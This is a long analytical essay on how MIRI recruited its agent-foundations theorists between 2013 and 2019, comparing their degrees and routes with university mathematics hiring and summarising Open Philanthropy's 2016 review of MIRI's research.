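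Both are about mathematics in general. Applied to MIRI's old problems, the argument counts against hiring contest medallists for their speed at solving problems others have stated, and in favour of hiring people who can turn a vague worry into an exact question. The commenter who drafted the 2024 open letter wanted to keep the theory team together for a related reason, so that such researchers would be ready if AI ever became able to help them.

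Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on agent foundations because they thought it would take too long. Fast machine proofs would have shortened part of that time, but in 2013 Yudkowsky estimated that getting a problem to the point where other people could take it on was 50% to 80% of the work. A machine that only proves what it is asked to prove would leave most of that preparation to be done.

Mathematicians may also have more to do after a proof than before it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. Weeks before his institute was due to open, Tsimerman still considered mathematics critical to a rigorous understanding of AI (*We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, 2026). He had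 told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without the right ideas.

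## The degrees, mathematics and routes of the people hired

MIRI hired eleven theorists, counting those it named as full-time researchers who started between 2013 and 2020 and whose announced work was mathematical or conceptual. It last announced a theory hire in 2019. The count excludes Yudkowsky, who founded the institute; Sotala and Altair, who joined in 2012; programmers, part-time staff, associates and interns; and Ryan Carey, who was an assistant research fellow for a fixed term. MIRI compared assistant fellows to postdoctoral researchers and research fellows to full-time faculty.

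### Degrees and earlier work

Most of the details below come from MIRI's announcements and the biographies on its *Our Team* page. "Not stated" means only that MIRI did not mention something.

| Researcher | Started | Highest degree on joining | Field | Contest record | Earlier job or study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | Bachelor's, Vienna | Mathematics | Not stated | Research on models of behaviour, Bristol |
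| Nate Soares | 2014 | Bachelor's, a college in Washington, D.C. | Computer science and economics | Some regional school contests | Programmer, Google |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate, UC Berkeley | Mathematics, thesis field not stated | Not stated | Data science, Quixey |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Master's, Stanford | Computer science, chiefly machine learning | Not stated | Student |
| Andrew Critch | 2015 | Doctorate, UC Berkeley | Mathematics: algebraic geometry applied to machine learning | Not stated | Trader, Jane Street Capital |
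| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate, UCLA | Mathematics: combinatorics | Not stated | Doctoral student |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Bachelor's, Stanford | Mathematics | Two Putnam honourable mentions | Programmer, Google |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Not stated; studied at Waterloo | Pure mathematics, with research in logic | Not stated | Deep learning, Google |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Bachelor's, Chicago | Mathematics, then doctoral study in logic | Not stated | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley |
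| Abram Demski | 2017 | Unclear; doctoral study at the University of Southern California | Computer science: models of the mind and general AI | Not stated | Doctoral student |
| Evan Hubinger | 2019 | Bachelor's, Harvey Mudd | Mathematics and computer science | Not stated | Internship at OpenAI |

Three of the eleven certainly held doctorates when they started, all in mathematics. Demski may have been a fourth. He accepted his fellowship on condition that he finish his doctorate, and he started the following year, which suggests that he had finished it. But in December 2024, months after he left, MIRI's team page still described him as completing it.

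Taylor had a master's degree, and five others had only a bachelor's, although Benson-Tilsen was on leave from a doctoral programme. MIRI does not say what degree Eisenstat took at Waterloo. It listed him at UC Berkeley for a workshop in November 2016 but did not say what he was doing there.

At least eight of the eleven had studied mathematics as a main subject. The other three, Soares, Taylor and Demski, had known degrees or doctoral studies in computer science, and Soares had also studied economics. None of the eleven is known to have held a doctorate in mathematical logic, the subject on which the Löbian obstacle depends. Eisenstat had done research in logic as a student, and Benson-Tilsen had begun a doctorate in Berkeley's Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science. Both joined in 2017, after MIRI had published its main papers on the obstacle and on logical induction.

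The first two hires had much less formal preparation. When MIRI interviewed Fallenstein for *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics, worked at Bristol on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour, and studied logic and AI outside work. Soares had learned logic from textbooks in a few months. MIRI therefore did not choose its first theorists for their academic record in the field.

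It is not known how many of the eleven had published in a refereed mathematics journal before they joined. MIRI's biographies mention doctorates and work on MIRI's own problems, but not earlier journal articles. *Benja Fallenstein*, an entry in the MaRDI portal, a German database of mathematical research, lists two papers, both published in conference proceedings in 2015, after Fallenstein had joined. The database carries a notice that its lists are incomplete. The three people with mathematics doctorates are the most likely to have published in journals beforehand.

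### Compared with the plan of 2012

In 2012 Muehlhauser wanted young people at the level of IMO medallists. MIRI did not mention an IMO medal for any of the eleven. Herreshoff has the strongest published contest record, with two honourable mentions in the Putnam Competition, the leading mathematics contest for university students in North America. Soares had won only regional school contests.

MIRI's silence about the other nine is weak evidence that they had no medals. It advertised Herreshoff's contest results and Bárász's perfect score at the IMO, and its *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentions the silver medal that James Payor, a programmer, had won at the International Olympiad in Informatics. It would probably have mentioned an IMO medal too. But its announcements were only a few sentences long, and it might have thought a doctorate more impressive than a medal won at school.

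MIRI also still wanted IMO medallists. Bárász, who also had a master's degree in mathematics with highest honours from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, accepted a job in 2015 but postponed it and seems never to have started. Christiano, who had a silver medal, worked with MIRI for years without joining its staff. If both had become employees, two of thirteen theorists would have been medallists, so MIRI had none partly because of who was willing to join.

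Some of the eleven may well have been at IMO medal level without having competed. Nobody can check this, because there is no agreed way to convert a qualification such as a doctorate in combinatorics into an IMO score.

They were young by academic standards, but older than the teenagers MIRI had hoped to reach through SPARC. Soares was 24 or 25 when he started full-time. Hubinger started in November 2019, six months after finishing his degree, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of his résumé. MIRI did not publish the others' ages. Six of the eleven had already worked in industry, and none came directly from a job as a lecturer or professor.

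Muehlhauser had worried that a hedge fund or Google might hire MIRI's recruits away, but MIRI also recruited from those kinds of employer. Three of the eleven came from Google, and Critch had been a trader.

The plan was to start with mathematical ability and add concern about AI afterwards. Soares did the reverse, as he recounts in *On saving the world*. At about fourteen he decided he wanted to change how governments work, and he later deliberately chose not to pursue mathematics because he thought political connections and charisma would be more useful. He went to college to study political science, switched to economics, and took computer science as a second subject to earn a living. He then tried three technology start-ups. Two failed, and he closed the third because an ordinary salary looked better.

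Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, was building a website in his spare time to teach people to think clearly. While researching it, he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he did. By his own account, he took an embarrassingly long time to read the rest of them, and many more months to decide that AI was a more urgent problem than government. He agreed with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013 and began working through its textbooks the next month. A recruiter who selected teenagers for mathematical promise would probably have missed him.

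At least nine of the eleven theorists had contributed to a result or paper on one of MIRI's own problems before they took a full-time job there. Herreshoff had worked on three of MIRI's papers, Benson-Tilsen had worked on *Logical Induction*, and Eisenstat had refuted Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths. Hubinger had been lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time and Critch had attended two research workshops, but it is less clear what either had produced before they were hired.

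In 2012 a reader told MIRI that the best predictor of mathematical ability was past achievement in original research. MIRI eventually followed this advice, though it looked mainly at research on its own questions. This was a better test of fitness for the job than an olympiad, but it meant that mathematicians had to work on MIRI's problems for some time, often unpaid, before MIRI could judge them this way.

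MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives another criterion, research taste, meaning a researcher's sense of which questions are worth pursuing and which answers would count as progress. MIRI said that it used to require an "extremely close fit" in taste, but thought it could relax this somewhat for its new programming-based research. Someone can show taste only by choosing problems, which contestants never have to do. Taste is also the quality most likely to be confused with agreement, as Steinhardt had complained.

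### How they reached MIRI

The next table separates the earliest known contact from the last known step before the job. Neither is necessarily the reason the person wanted to join or the reason MIRI made an offer.

| Researcher | First known contact | Last known step before the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | Wrote about the Löbian obstacle, by March 2013 | Fourth workshop, December 2013 |
| Soares | Read the Sequences, around the start of 2013 | Workshop, December 2013, then associate |
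| LaVictoire | Knew people around MIRI, by 2012 | Workshop, May 2014 |
| Taylor | Workshop, April 2013 | CFAR workshop, January 2015 |
| Critch | Helped found CFAR, 2012 | Not stated |
| Garrabrant | Visit to MIRI, 2014 | Summer fellows program, July 2015 |
| Herreshoff | Worked with Yudkowsky, by 2009 | Workshop, December 2016 |
| Eisenstat | Workshop and Waterloo group, 2015 | Workshop, March 2017 |
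| Benson-Tilsen | Visit to MIRI, 2014 | Workshop, November 2016 |
| Demski | Workshop, July 2013 | Paid associate, 2016 |
| Hubinger | MIRI internship, 2018 | The same internship, as far as is known |

Of the eleven, only Soares's first encounter with MIRI's ideas is clearly documented. The others may have heard of MIRI years before their first known contact with it. Taylor, for example, must already have had some connection to MIRI when it invited her to the April 2013 workshop.

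At least eight of the eleven had contact with LessWrong or CFAR before they joined. Soares read the forum, Eisenstat used a local LessWrong mailing list, and Critch had helped to found CFAR. Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had all received advice or teaching from CFAR. The rationalist community was therefore very likely MIRI's main source of theorists, but these ties do not show how many of them it introduced to MIRI. In its announcements, MIRI does not credit HPMOR with bringing in any of the eleven.

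There is better evidence of how MIRI got to know them once they were in contact.

| Step before the full-time job | Number of the eleven |
|---|---|
| Any MIRI workshop | 11 |
| One of the seven research workshops of 2012 to 2014 | 7 |
| Research associate | At least 4 |
| Individual visit in 2014 | 3 |
| Summer fellows program | 2, probably 3 |
| MIRI internship | 1 |
| AIRCS workshop | None known |

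All eleven had attended at least one MIRI workshop. Hubinger's was a weekend workshop in July 2018 for interns from MIRI and from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, so it was less of a hiring test than the earlier ones. He probably also attended that year's summer fellows program, since MIRI (2018) said its six summer interns did.

The four people hired in 2017 had all attended the same three-day workshop in November 2016. Seven of the thirteen participants did not work at MIRI, and MIRI employed four of those seven by the following July. But MIRI had signed up Demski before the workshop, and all four had already worked with it.

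MIRI was much less successful at finding staff among newcomers. In the summer of 2015 it ran six three-day introductory workshops for people from different backgrounds. MIRI's lists include 40 guests from outside the institute, and it later employed three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat. It had already met Garrabrant and Demski by 2014, so Eisenstat is the only one it may have first met through the workshops.

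That is three guests out of 40, compared with seven out of 34 at the earlier research workshops. The difference could well be due to chance, and Demski is in both groups. The 2015 workshops were also shorter and had other purposes. One guest, Vanessa Kosoy, became a research associate. Another, Future of Life Institute co-founder Victoria Krakovna, later worked at Google DeepMind and advised MIRI.

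Going from first contact to a job usually took a long time. Soares and Fallenstein each took about a year, the shortest gaps on record except perhaps Garrabrant's. Demski took about four years and Herreshoff nearly eight. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) described a process much like the one in the table. It advised aspiring theorists to discuss problems on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, or to join a MIRIx group. It said it then generally hired people it had got to know through these channels, visits and the summer program.

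### Programmers, associates and interns

The counts depend on who is classed as a theorist and who as a programmer. Jesse Liptrap, one of the first two engineers MIRI announced in 2017, had spent four years at Google and had a doctorate in mathematics from UC Santa Barbara on the category theory behind a kind of quantum computer. If he were counted as a theorist, four of the twelve theorists would have had mathematics doctorates.

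The other engineer, Nick Tarleton, had studied computer science and decision science at Carnegie Mellon and had been lead architect at Quixey, LaVictoire's former employer. His route was much like a theorist's, since he was writing papers with Carl Shulman by 2009 and attended the first summer fellows program in 2015.

Most of the programmers MIRI announced in 2018 had less formal training in mathematics. Shlegeris had majored in computer science at the Australian National University, with minors in mathematics and physics, though MIRI did not count him among its 2018 hires in its review of the year. Ben Weinstein-Raun had a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Virginia Tech and had worked on self-driving cars. He came to MIRI through an AIRCS workshop. Payor had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, then spent three years at a software company. The donor Jaan Tallinn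 initially funded Kmett's job, according to MIRI (2018).

Two later recruits, Nix and Kennedy, are harder to classify because MIRI (2019) did not specify their work. Nix, a mathematics student at Oberlin College, had done research on dark matter and on teaching school mathematics to neural networks. Kennedy had a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and had worked for a data science company before studying existential risk independently. Counting both as theorists would bring the total to thirteen, of whom only three certainly had doctorates.

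In 2014 MIRI also hired two part-time researchers (MIRI, 2014). Rob Bensinger was to explain open problems, starting with how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains it. Katja Grace worked on forecasting rather than on MIRI's mathematics, although she was one of the few people there with graduate training in logic. According to MIRI's team page, she was "sometimes" a doctoral student in logic, computation and methodology at Carnegie Mellon.

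Counting only employees understates the mathematical training of the people working on MIRI's problems, because some of the associates were as well qualified as the employees. Stuart Armstrong had a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford, and Kosoy had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Tel Aviv University and worked as an algorithm engineer. Ramana Kumar attended MIRI workshops in 2013 and 2016 while at Cambridge and was later an associate based at DeepMind.

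Internships seldom led to a theory job. Nine interns spent an average of two and a half months at MIRI in 2018. By the following May, MIRI was interested in hiring three of them and had made offers to two, but it announced only Hubinger as a full-time theorist. Alex Appel, from the University of Nevada, Reno, attended a MIRI workshop in March 2017, was an intern in 2018 and also worked as a contractor. Appel published at least six research posts in 2018, as many as some full-time staff.

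### What so small a group cannot show

Each of the eleven theorists makes up nine percentage points, so the share with doctorates is 27% or 36%, depending on when Demski finished his. Chance also matters a lot. If one in five of the people MIRI might have hired had an IMO medal, and it picked eleven of them without regard to medals, there would be a 9% chance of picking no medallists.

The records also leave out almost everyone MIRI did not hire. For instance, MIRI did not publish the degrees of its workshop applicants. Three of the eleven people hired had mathematics doctorates, which would suggest a strong preference for doctorates if only one in twenty applicants had one, but would suggest that MIRI gave them little weight if half did.

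It is also impossible to tell which training produced the best research. *Logical Induction*, the result Soares rated highest, had five authors. Garrabrant and Critch had mathematics doctorates, Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student in logic, Taylor had a master's in computer science, and Soares had no degree in mathematics. Garrabrant had the central idea, which is a point in favour of doctorates, but this is only one case, and four colleagues helped him develop the idea.

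Some hires may be missing. MIRI called the list of researchers on its team page "non-exhaustive", and it named only seven of the nine research staff it recruited in 2018 and 2019. Its workshop lists also contain mistakes. They give the same eight names for April and July 2013, although twelve people attended in April, and the same ten names for two workshops in 2017. These errors do not change the count of eleven, but they make any single list an unreliable guide to when someone first attended a workshop.

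The last event before a job can also get too much credit. Taylor had accepted her post by June 2015, according to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, so the summer program that July cannot have recruited her. Also in June, Soares said in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that another researcher or two were already "pretty far along in the pipeline". Critch or Garrabrant may have been one of them. If Garrabrant was, the program that seems to have recruited him may only have settled a decision that he and MIRI were close to making.

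People's memories can make a route look tidier than it was. Soares called his account a "rationalist coming-of-age story" and warned that it left out most of his life, including a year in which he burned out and gave up on his plans. The written record is also biased towards the forum, because LessWrong posts stay online for years while conversations with friends go unrecorded.

Many of the routes overlapped. Before he joined MIRI, Garrabrant had visited it, attended a workshop, posted results on its forum, gone through the summer program and held a paid associateship. Adding up the successes of each channel would count him five times. To find out which route mattered, MIRI would have had to offer similar candidates different routes, and it never had enough candidates to do that.

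## How universities hire mathematicians and logicians, and how MIRI differed

University mathematicians reach their jobs by a much more uniform route than MIRI's eleven theorists did. In the United States, they first earn a doctorate, which usually takes five or six years after a bachelor's degree. Students pass examinations in several areas of mathematics, then write a thesis under a professor. Most who want a research career next take one or more postdoctoral posts, temporary jobs of two or three years in which they publish papers and usually teach.

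A mathematician applies for a tenure-track job, which can become permanent, with a CV, a research plan, a statement about teaching and at least three letters of reference. The letters matter a lot because most members of a department can't judge a paper outside their own area. A specialist can tell them whether a theorem was hard to prove, whether others had tried, and how the applicant compares with people at the same career stage. A committee draws up a shortlist, and the department invites a few candidates for a day or two of talks and interviews. The professors then vote, and a dean usually has to approve their choice.

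A new assistant professor has about six years before the tenure review, when the department collects new letters from specialists at other universities, including some the candidate did not suggest. The professors vote again, and university committees can overrule them. Candidates who are denied tenure normally have to leave, while those who get it can stay until retirement in all but extreme circumstances. The whole path from bachelor's degree to tenure takes roughly 13 to 17 years.

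### How many mathematicians get such a job

American universities award about 2,000 doctorates in mathematics a year, but departments with doctoral programmes try to fill only about 300 tenure-track jobs, according to *Temporal dynamics of faculty hiring in mathematics* (FitzGerald, Huang and colleagues, 2023). More than 70% of those jobs go to people who are not new PhDs, a share the paper takes from *Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition during 2018–2019* (Jahan, Barr and colleagues), an American Mathematical Society survey that set out to cover 634 departments. Fewer than 90 new PhDs a year, or less than one in twenty, can therefore go straight into one of these jobs.

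The chances are better over a whole career. FitzGerald and colleagues used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate, to find more than 120,000 people with doctorates from 150 American universities. They counted anyone who later supervised a doctorate as a professor. Their main analysis covered the 81,691 people who graduated between 1950 and 2015, and 16% of them had become professors at one of the 150 universities.

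That share has fallen over time, even for the ten universities with the steadiest record of placing their graduates. After adjusting for department prestige and some other factors, a man's odds fell by nearly 4% with each later year of graduation. Women had lower odds than men, though the gap narrowed. The method doesn't show who wanted an academic job, and it leaves out professors at colleges without doctoral programmes. It also leaves out recent graduates who haven't had time to supervise anyone, but the number of new professors had already stopped growing by about 1970, while the number of doctorates kept rising.

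Training more mathematicians does not create more posts for them. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) cites research that found hiring depended more on budgets, tenure and long-term commitments than on short-term changes in the number of degrees awarded.

### Where logicians fit

Logicians have to look for university jobs in three kinds of department. Mathematics departments hire people who work on set theory, model theory or computability. Philosophy departments hire logicians interested in truth, necessity or rational belief, and computer science departments hire those who work on type theory or on checking programs by proof. Each discipline has its own journals and conferences, and each department compares logicians with candidates who are not logicians. When its only logician retires, a mathematics department may hire a geometer instead.

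The subjects that mathematics departments want change over time. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (2020) tracked recruitment by looking for new authors at each institution who had finished their doctorates at least two years before. The weight of subjects such as probability theory changed quickly in some departments, and departments with higher status changed faster. A student who chooses logic at 22 therefore has to guess whether departments will want logicians a decade later.

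There seems to be no placement rate for logicians to compare with the 16% for mathematicians in general. FitzGerald and colleagues did not separate logicians from other mathematicians, and their method can miss people who took jobs outside mathematics departments, as logicians often do.

MIRI's research problems made this difficulty worse. The Löbian obstacle belongs to mathematical logic, the prisoner's dilemma between copies mostly to philosophy, and programs that read each other's code to computer science. Someone who worked on all three would have had trouble finding a department whose members could judge all of their work. MIRI could hire such a person without asking which department they belonged in.

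### The two systems side by side

| | American research university | MIRI, 2013 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Doctorate, usually followed by a postdoctoral post | None required |
| Evidence of ability | Published papers and specialists' letters | Work on MIRI's own problems, at workshops or online |
| Who judges | The department, outside specialists and the university | MIRI's staff |
| Length of trial | About six years between appointment and tenure | From a week at a workshop to months as an intern or associate |
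| First contact to post | Some months from application, after seven or more years of training | About one to eight years |
| Pay and security | Paid throughout, permanent after tenure | Associates mostly unpaid until late 2015, no tenure |
| Personal contacts | Supervisors, co-authors and letter writers | MIRI's researchers, CFAR and LessWrong |

The biggest difference is the evidence used to judge candidates. A university committee reads finished papers and relies on letters to learn how much the candidate contributed to joint work. MIRI's researchers had often spent a week at a whiteboard with the candidate and knew who had thought of what. This suited MIRI because its work consisted largely of finding the right question, and a finished paper shows the final question but not the ones tried before it.

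MIRI's hiring, however, lacked an independent check. The people who judged a candidate had usually worked with them, liked the same problems and hoped for a new colleague. University departments can also show favouritism, but at tenure review they have to get assessments from people elsewhere who gain nothing if the candidate stays.

MIRI's route was quicker for someone without a doctorate. Soares received a job offer about a year after reading the Sequences, though no mathematics department would have considered him. The route was less attractive to someone who already had a doctorate, because the job was much less secure. When Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's finances in 2016, MIRI had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve, enough for about 14 to 17 months at the spending it expected that year. MIRI kept its theorists for much longer than that, but when its leaders lost faith in agent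 foundations in 2024, the whole team had to leave. A university that loses interest in a subject usually waits for its tenured professors to retire.

### Laboratories and institutes that hire on trial

Industrial laboratories are a fairer comparison than universities, because MIRI had no students to teach and no degrees to award. Many laboratories take doctoral students as interns for about three months and later offer jobs to some of them. OpenAI gave Shlegeris a month's trial before MIRI hired him, and Hubinger had been an intern there. By this standard, MIRI's internships and paid associateships were quite ordinary.

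MIRI's workshops resembled visitor programs at established mathematics institutes. The American Institute of Mathematics holds week-long workshops where invited mathematicians work on a list of open problems, and the Institute for Advanced Study invites researchers for a year or so without promising them a permanent place. Neither uses these visits mainly to find staff, so a guest has less reason to worry about making a bad impression than at a MIRI workshop.

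A trial that did not lead to a job left a recruit with less at MIRI than at an industrial laboratory. An intern at a large laboratory earns a salary, gains experience that other employers recognise, and may publish a paper. A MIRI associate before late 2015 mostly worked unpaid on problems that few other employers cared about. After 2018, when MIRI kept most of its results private, an intern there might have had little to show anyone else. Laboratories also commonly expect a doctorate or publications before they let someone lead research, so MIRI took a greater risk on its recruits.

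### Was MIRI more insular than a university?

Universities hire from narrow circles, and so did MIRI, which found most of its theorists among people who already knew its staff, CFAR or LessWrong.

FitzGerald and colleagues measured this by giving each department two scores. A department's authority score rises when its graduates become professors at departments with high hub scores. Its hub score rises when it hires people who trained at departments with high authority scores. Each score depends on the other, so the researchers calculated them together. Fourteen departments, including Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford, held about 72% of the total authority between 1950 and 2019. A graduate hired by a leading department adds more to the score, so this doesn't mean their graduates got 72% of the jobs. The share was also bound to be high, because the researchers chose the 14 for having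 had one of the seven highest scores in at least one decade.

Only about 15% to 25% of the mathematicians who became professors at one of the 150 universities worked in a department with a higher authority score than the one that had trained them. The order of departments did change somewhat over the seven decades, as Carnegie Mellon rose steadily while MIT and Yale fell.

Other subjects look similar. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 people who taught in 10,612 American departments between 2011 and 2020. Five universities had trained one in eight of the tenure-track professors. Only 12% in computer science and 6% in economics worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. *Where are GIScience Faculty Hired from?* (2025) gives older figures, in which five programmes had trained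 34% of political scientists and 39% of historians.

In *The dynamics of faculty hiring networks*, Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021) compared computer models of how such steep hierarchies could arise with the careers of about 19,000 professors of business, computer science and history. The most likely explanation was that departments hire both from places that have already produced many professors and from places that resemble themselves. MIRI clearly also hired from places that resembled itself.

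Concentration does not prove that a system is unfair. Larremore, who worked on both studies, told Matteo Rini of *Physics Magazine* that even a system based purely on merit would have some centres that train more professors than others. MIRI could offer a similar defence. In 2013 hardly anyone outside its circle had spent time on its problems, so it had few other places to find people with experience of them. This defence weakened after 2015, when many more people were working on AI safety.

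MIRI was more open than a mathematics department in one respect, because it hired people without doctorates. The eleven had studied at eight or more universities, including Vienna and Waterloo. At least five had been at one of the 14 elite universities, so MIRI drew on these universities but did not depend on them. The academic route also favours people from academic families. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a survey of eight fields that found professors were 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a doctorate.

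One difference that counts against MIRI is that universities compete with one another. A candidate whom Princeton turns down can apply to dozens of other departments, some of which will disagree with Princeton about which work is interesting. For most of the 2010s, someone who wanted a full-time job in agent foundations had one likely employer, so a mistake by MIRI was hard to correct.

Second, MIRI's recruits mostly shared the controversial beliefs that AI could destroy humanity and that a particular kind of mathematics might help prevent it. Mathematicians at the leading departments have much the same training, but they don't need to agree on anything outside mathematics, and a number theorist can get a job without believing that number theory is urgent. Like a narrow academic network, MIRI could miss good people, but it also risked missing a mistake in its whole approach, because few people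 in its circle were likely to notice if this kind of mathematics couldn't help.

### Open Philanthropy's review of the research

Good results could still have justified MIRI's hiring. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside review of them. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months and favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether another hire would be likely to contribute much. The review is therefore an unusually useful test of recruitment. It left out the work of the early workshops, partly because Christiano had contributed to it and was by then advising Open Philanthropy.

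The other three advisers were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah of Google Brain. Two advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up, and Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisers were knowledgeable but not neutral, since Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013 and Christiano had worked with MIRI for years.

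Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. He published his predictions with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers: good / "meh" / bad | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% / 65% / 25% | Impressive work that few people could do |
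| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Fairly easy, with gaps in the proofs |

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote the first paper, about a program that replaces itself with new versions, each of which checks the proofs of the next. They avoided the Löbian obstacle by assuming a series of infinite sets, each too large for the usual axioms to prove that it exists. A program that will be replaced ten times starts with ten such sets, and each replacement uses one up. They also wrote software that produced the necessary proofs automatically.

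The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, since it required advanced logic and programming. This is the best evidence in the review that MIRI could do work of a high academic standard. But Kumar was a Cambridge-trained specialist who never joined the staff, and Soares said MIRI had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's contribution. It supports MIRI's practice of working with academics more than its choice of employees.

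The reviewers were much less impressed by the papers that Garrabrant, Taylor and their colleagues wrote. *Inductive Coherence* defined a way for probabilities of mathematical statements to improve with time while respecting the logical relations between them. One outside reviewer saw no reason to prefer this definition to others, and pointed out that the algorithm was impossibly slow. The reviewer, who had also looked briefly at two or three other MIRI papers, thought the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

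An adviser raised a more basic objection. A system that never detects some pattern can still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and a system that would eventually reason perfectly can be dangerous if it has to act before then. The adviser preferred research on faults in existing systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards that tends to overestimate future rewards. Researchers had found a correction that worked in modern systems.

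*Asymptotic Convergence* is about choosing between forecasters when the outcomes arrive later and later. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and another thought a competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two". The first reviewer also found several problems in the proofs and some relevant work that the authors had missed. Soares, who had expected no serious technical flaws, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

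The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares had a good answer, because the paper included a case designed to make that method fail. In that case, one toss of a fair coin determines a long run of outcomes. If it lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads is right many times in a row, and the standard method gives that forecaster more and more weight for guessing a single toss correctly.

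Each adviser also compared the work with other research on AI safety. One rated the Fallenstein and Kumar paper "fairly typical" in promise, and another rated it less promising than usual. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* rated it somewhere between not especially relevant and less promising than usual. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced AI with very large effects on the world within 20 years. By 2023, MIRI researchers' median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence fell well within that period.

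Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. The reviews suggest that a lack of supervision was holding MIRI's research back, though MIRI did not think so. An experienced colleague from the right field would probably have known the papers the authors missed and tightened the proofs before anyone else saw them.

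The review directly affected recruitment. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It also worried that MIRI's staff had little contact with universities and that only Taylor had much practical experience of machine learning. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable.

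### The second opinion

The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Its algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. As a result, the prices must reflect both logical relations and statistical patterns.

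Soares argued that this result changed the value of the two papers the reviewers had disliked. He agreed that neither was very interesting alone, but they set out the two seemingly incompatible approaches that Garrabrant later combined. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could not have known this, so the review probably underrated them.

Thirteen months after the first grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

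Open Philanthropy had changed its mind less than the money suggests. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, and it now thought only that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. When it gave MIRI another grant in 2019, it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

A tenure committee that received one glowing letter and several doubtful ones would probably turn the candidate down. Open Philanthropy could reasonably decide differently because it was paying for a small chance of a large benefit from research that few other funders would support. But its grant should not count as a finding that MIRI's theorists were as good as tenured mathematicians.

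### Publications, and MIRI's case against academic measures

MIRI's researchers did publish in refereed venues. In 2015 the Fallenstein and Kumar paper appeared at a leading conference on computer-assisted proof, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano presented a paper at a conference on logic and rationality. In 2016 Taylor, Fallenstein and Jan Leike published at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-regarded AI conference. They showed how players in a game can learn about one another without ruling out in advance how the others actually behave. Soares thought this paper would have impressed outside reviewers more than any of the four in the table, but Open Philanthropy did not review it.

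Other papers appeared at smaller meetings, including two at conferences on artificial general intelligence in 2014 and 2016. Soares presented *The Value Learning Problem* at a workshop on ethics, according to MIRI's list of its papers. A computer science department would give credit for the stronger conference papers, because most of that field publishes at conferences. Mathematicians mainly count journal articles, so a mathematics department would give these papers less credit. For most of the eleven, this record would have been weak support for a tenure-track application in mathematics.

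Soares thought such measures were a poor guide to MIRI's work. MIRI chose questions that did not suit the usual methods of computer science, hoping that some were neglected but not especially hard. He called this picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". MIRI was a separate institute partly because such problems were "often an awkward fit for academia". He also said that choosing a problem was a matter of mathematical intuition, which is very hard to explain.

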